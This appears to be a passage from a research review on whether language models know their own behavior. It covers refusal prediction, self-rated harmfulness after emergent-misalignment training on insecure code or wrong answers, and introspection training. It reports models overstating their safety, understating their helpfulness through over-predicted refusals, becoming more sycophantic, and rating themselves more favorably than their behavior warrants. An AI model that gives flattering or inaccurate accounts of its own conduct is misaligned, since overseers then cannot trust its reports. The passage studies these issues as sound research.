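| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 3.51 | −0.42 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 2.40 | +0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 3.29 | −0.86 |

GPT-5.2's figures imply that it predicted about 85% of its refusals and wrongly predicted refusal for about 8% of the requests it answered. Llama predicted almost all of its refusals but also wrongly predicted refusal for at least a fifth of the requests it answered. It therefore had the lowest accuracy, even though its predictions separated refusals from answers better than GPT-5.2's did.

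Subtracting misses from false alarms shows whether a model overstated or understated its refusal rate. Sonnet 4 made 60 false alarms and 3 misses in 900 predictions, so it overstated its rate by about 6 points. GPT-5.2 made 45 false alarms and 55 misses, so it understated its rate by about 1 point. Whether such a gap makes the model look better than it is depends on the request. A model that predicts it will refuse to give instructions for a weapon and then gives them has overrated its safety, while one that predicts it will refuse a chemistry student's homework question and then answers it has underrated its helpfulness.

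Based on the published error rates, Sonnet 4 made about 27 errors on borderline requests, which the models almost always answered, and about 31 on likely harmful requests. It failed to predict only 3 refusals, so nearly all of these errors were predicted refusals of requests it then answered. About half made it look stricter toward likely harmful requests than it was, but the rest made it look too restrictive toward borderline ones. This looks more like a general tendency to predict refusal than self-enhancement, though errors were over twice as frequent on likely harmful requests as on borderline ones.

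The results also depend on what counts as a refusal. Claude and GPT often decline part of a request and help with the rest, and Gondil's main analysis could count these responses as refusals. When only full refusals counted, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 56.8%, below Llama's 79.7%.

### Why refusals are easier to predict

Sonnet 4.5 either refused or answered about nine in ten of Gondil's requests whatever the wording, and it predicted these outcomes correctly at least 96% of the time. Its accuracy was below 80% for requests that it refused in some wordings but not in others. GPT-5.2 was inconsistent in this way on a quarter of the requests, and its accuracy on those was between 66% and 69%.

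Part of that drop was unavoidable. Each request normally had three wordings, and a model that was inconsistent on a request refused one or two of them. The same prediction for all three could therefore be right at most 67% of the time. GPT-5.2's accuracy was close to that limit, so its errors on these requests may reflect unpredictable behavior more than poor self-knowledge. With three wordings, a request's refusal rate can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%, which explains why almost no request had a rate between 40% and 60%. That gap is therefore weak evidence for Gondil's interpretation that models are rarely undecided.

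Predicting a refusal also requires less information than predicting a rate. The model is given the request and has to predict only one feature of one response, which often shows in the first sentence. To predict how often it gives in to users on chemistry questions, it would need information about its average behavior across conversations it has no access to.

But seeing the exact question helped Blandfort and Pawar's models much less. Their sycophancy test also used only one kind of situation, and a model had to judge in which subjects it would give in slightly more often, whereas Gondil's requests ranged from educational questions to demands for obviously harmful material. A model could predict most of its refusals in Gondil's set by judging how harmful a request looked, and any other assistant with similar training could probably have done the same. Gondil did not ask the models to predict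 one another's refusals, so the high accuracy is good evidence that they know what assistants refuse but much weaker evidence that they know anything particular about themselves.

### Self-ratings after harmful training

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, found that training that changed a model's behavior also changed its self-description, which would not happen if models only described assistants in general. The researchers trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code. Such training can make a model broadly harmful, an effect known as emergent misalignment. They then trained the models again on correct answers or secure code to reverse the effect.

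Each model responded ten times to each of 320 provocative prompts, and the most harmful score for each prompt was kept. The models also rated their own harmfulness in four formats, such as choosing between "harmless" and "harmful" or giving a number. The table shows the averages on scales from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

| Training data | Stage | Measured harmfulness | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
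| Trivia | After harmful training | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Trivia | After corrective training | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Code | After harmful training | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Code | After corrective training | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Before any of this training, the models had an average measured harmfulness of 0.07. Across all 15 versions, self-rated and measured harmfulness correlated at .79. This doesn't contradict the correlation of .04 from Blandfort and Pawar, who asked in which situations a given model would misbehave more. A model's self-ratings might reflect that it has become worse overall without predicting the situations in which it behaves worse.

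The two columns are not on a common scale, because one reflects the worst of ten responses and the other an average of questionnaire answers, so small differences between them mean little. The changes after corrective training are more informative. In the trivia models, self-rated harmfulness fell by 0.48 but measured harmfulness by only 0.28. Measured harmfulness fell to 0.18 in the largest GPT-4.1 model but remained at about 0.55 on average in the two smaller ones, although their self-ratings improved. After corrective training, these smaller models probably rated themselves more favorably than their behavior warranted.

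The trivia results may have a simpler explanation. A model trained to answer questions incorrectly may also answer incorrectly when asked whether it is good or evil, and training it on correct answers would reverse this. Its self-ratings would then change with its harmfulness without drawing on any knowledge of it. Training on insecure code does not teach a model to answer questions falsely, so the code models are better evidence. Their self-ratings also followed their behavior, though the changes were smaller.

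Vaugrante and colleagues raise the related concern that harmful training may teach a model to describe itself as harmful. A model that has learned to play a villain will act and talk like one. A generic-agent control would have shown whether the retrained models described all assistants as harmful.

### Training models to predict themselves

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models to predict one property of the response they would give to a prompt, such as its second character, or whether the next number they gave in a sequence would be even. Without training, the models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. After training on 30,000 examples of its own behavior, GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of prompts rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

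To test whether this reflected self-knowledge, Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the first one's behavior and compared their predictions. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, even though GPT-4o is generally more capable and had seen the same number of examples. When they then changed a model's behavior through further training, its predictions changed to match. This suggests that a trained model can use information about itself that another model trained on its behavior lacks.

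The ability did not extend to long responses, such as stories, or to related tasks that required self-knowledge. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) notes that Binder's models needed special training to show strong signs of introspection, so it is unclear whether ordinary models have the ability. Most of the properties the models predicted, such as the second character of an answer, also don't reflect well or badly on a model, so these predictions can show self-knowledge but not self-enhancement.

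Blandfort and Pawar repeated this training with four newer models and then asked them about their behavior. The table shows how well each model predicted its individual responses before and after training, and how well its self-reports tracked the frequency of its behavior.

| Model | Individual responses predicted correctly | Correlation of self-reports with conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46% → 74% | .18 → .19 |
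| Qwen3 30B | 34% → 70% | .13 → .20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% → 65% | .03 → −.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62% → 71% | .02 → .04 |

All four models became better at predicting individual responses, but their self-reports of conduct hardly improved. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that a model is already computing its response when it reads a prompt, so training only has to teach it to report something about that computation. However, no single computation contains a rate across many situations. Their hypothesis fits the contrast between Gondil's results and their own.

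They also trained models to predict their own rate of yes-saying, which is how much more often a model claims a behavior when the question is worded so that "yes" claims it than when "no" does. After training, the models predicted their yes-saying much better, including on new topics. But training also changed their yes-saying. A model trained on its record may therefore learn to describe how it behaved before training.

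Blandfort and Pawar report that Llama, whose behavior changed the most, made predictions that in part matched its training target better than its own behavior. Their published figures seem to show the opposite, with Llama's predictions correlating at .93 with its own behavior and .74 with the training target. The figures for Qwen 2.5 72B do support their claim, with correlations of .85 with its own behavior and .95 with the training target.

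Training can also make a model easier for anyone to predict. After training, Gemma's self-reports on the test of biased decisions improved by .41, but predictions based on other models' behavior also improved by .12, because Gemma now behaved more like them. The remaining .29 or so might be a gain in self-knowledge. By the same calculation, the other three models gained .07 to .14, and there was no consistent gain on sycophancy or exam accuracy.

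### Explanations that follow behavior

A model's self-description can stay accurate when its behavior changes. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models, mainly Qwen3 8B, to report whether a particular cue had influenced them. In one task, the model was given an exam question with a hint at the answer and had to predict how its answer would change without the hint, which the researchers could check by removing it. The training examples all described the original model's behavior, and a second part of the training discouraged the model from departing from that behavior.

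The trained model's behavior still drifted from the original model's in some cases. In those cases, the trained model's explanations matched its current behavior 79% of the time on exam hints, 82% on whether it judged a moral story more leniently when the user told it in the first person, and 63% on whether the user's stated role affected a refusal. The model had never seen an example that described its new behavior. When further training made the same model more sycophantic, its explanations reflected that change too.

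Guo and colleagues also tested whether the model's answers and explanations share a mechanism. They copied the model's internal activity from one exam question to another and measured the effect on both. Changes that altered one usually altered the other in the same direction (a correlation of .89), which suggests that the explanation uses some of the same computation as the answer. In a model trained without the restraint on drift, the correlation was .53.

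That restraint may explain why these results differ from Blandfort and Pawar's. Without it, Guo and colleagues' models also explained the original model's behavior better than their own. Blandfort and Pawar do not describe a comparable restraint in their training, and they might have found less outdated self-description with one. The tasks also differed. Saying whether a hint changed one answer is closer to predicting a single response than to estimating how often hints change answers, and nobody has shown that the restraint helps models estimate that frequency.

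Even in Guo and colleagues' models, accurate explanations would not rule out a favorable bias, because the scoring recorded only whether each explanation matched the model's behavior. A model that wrongly reported ignoring a hint in 20% of cases would get the same score as one that wrongly reported following it in 20%, although only the first error would make the model look better.
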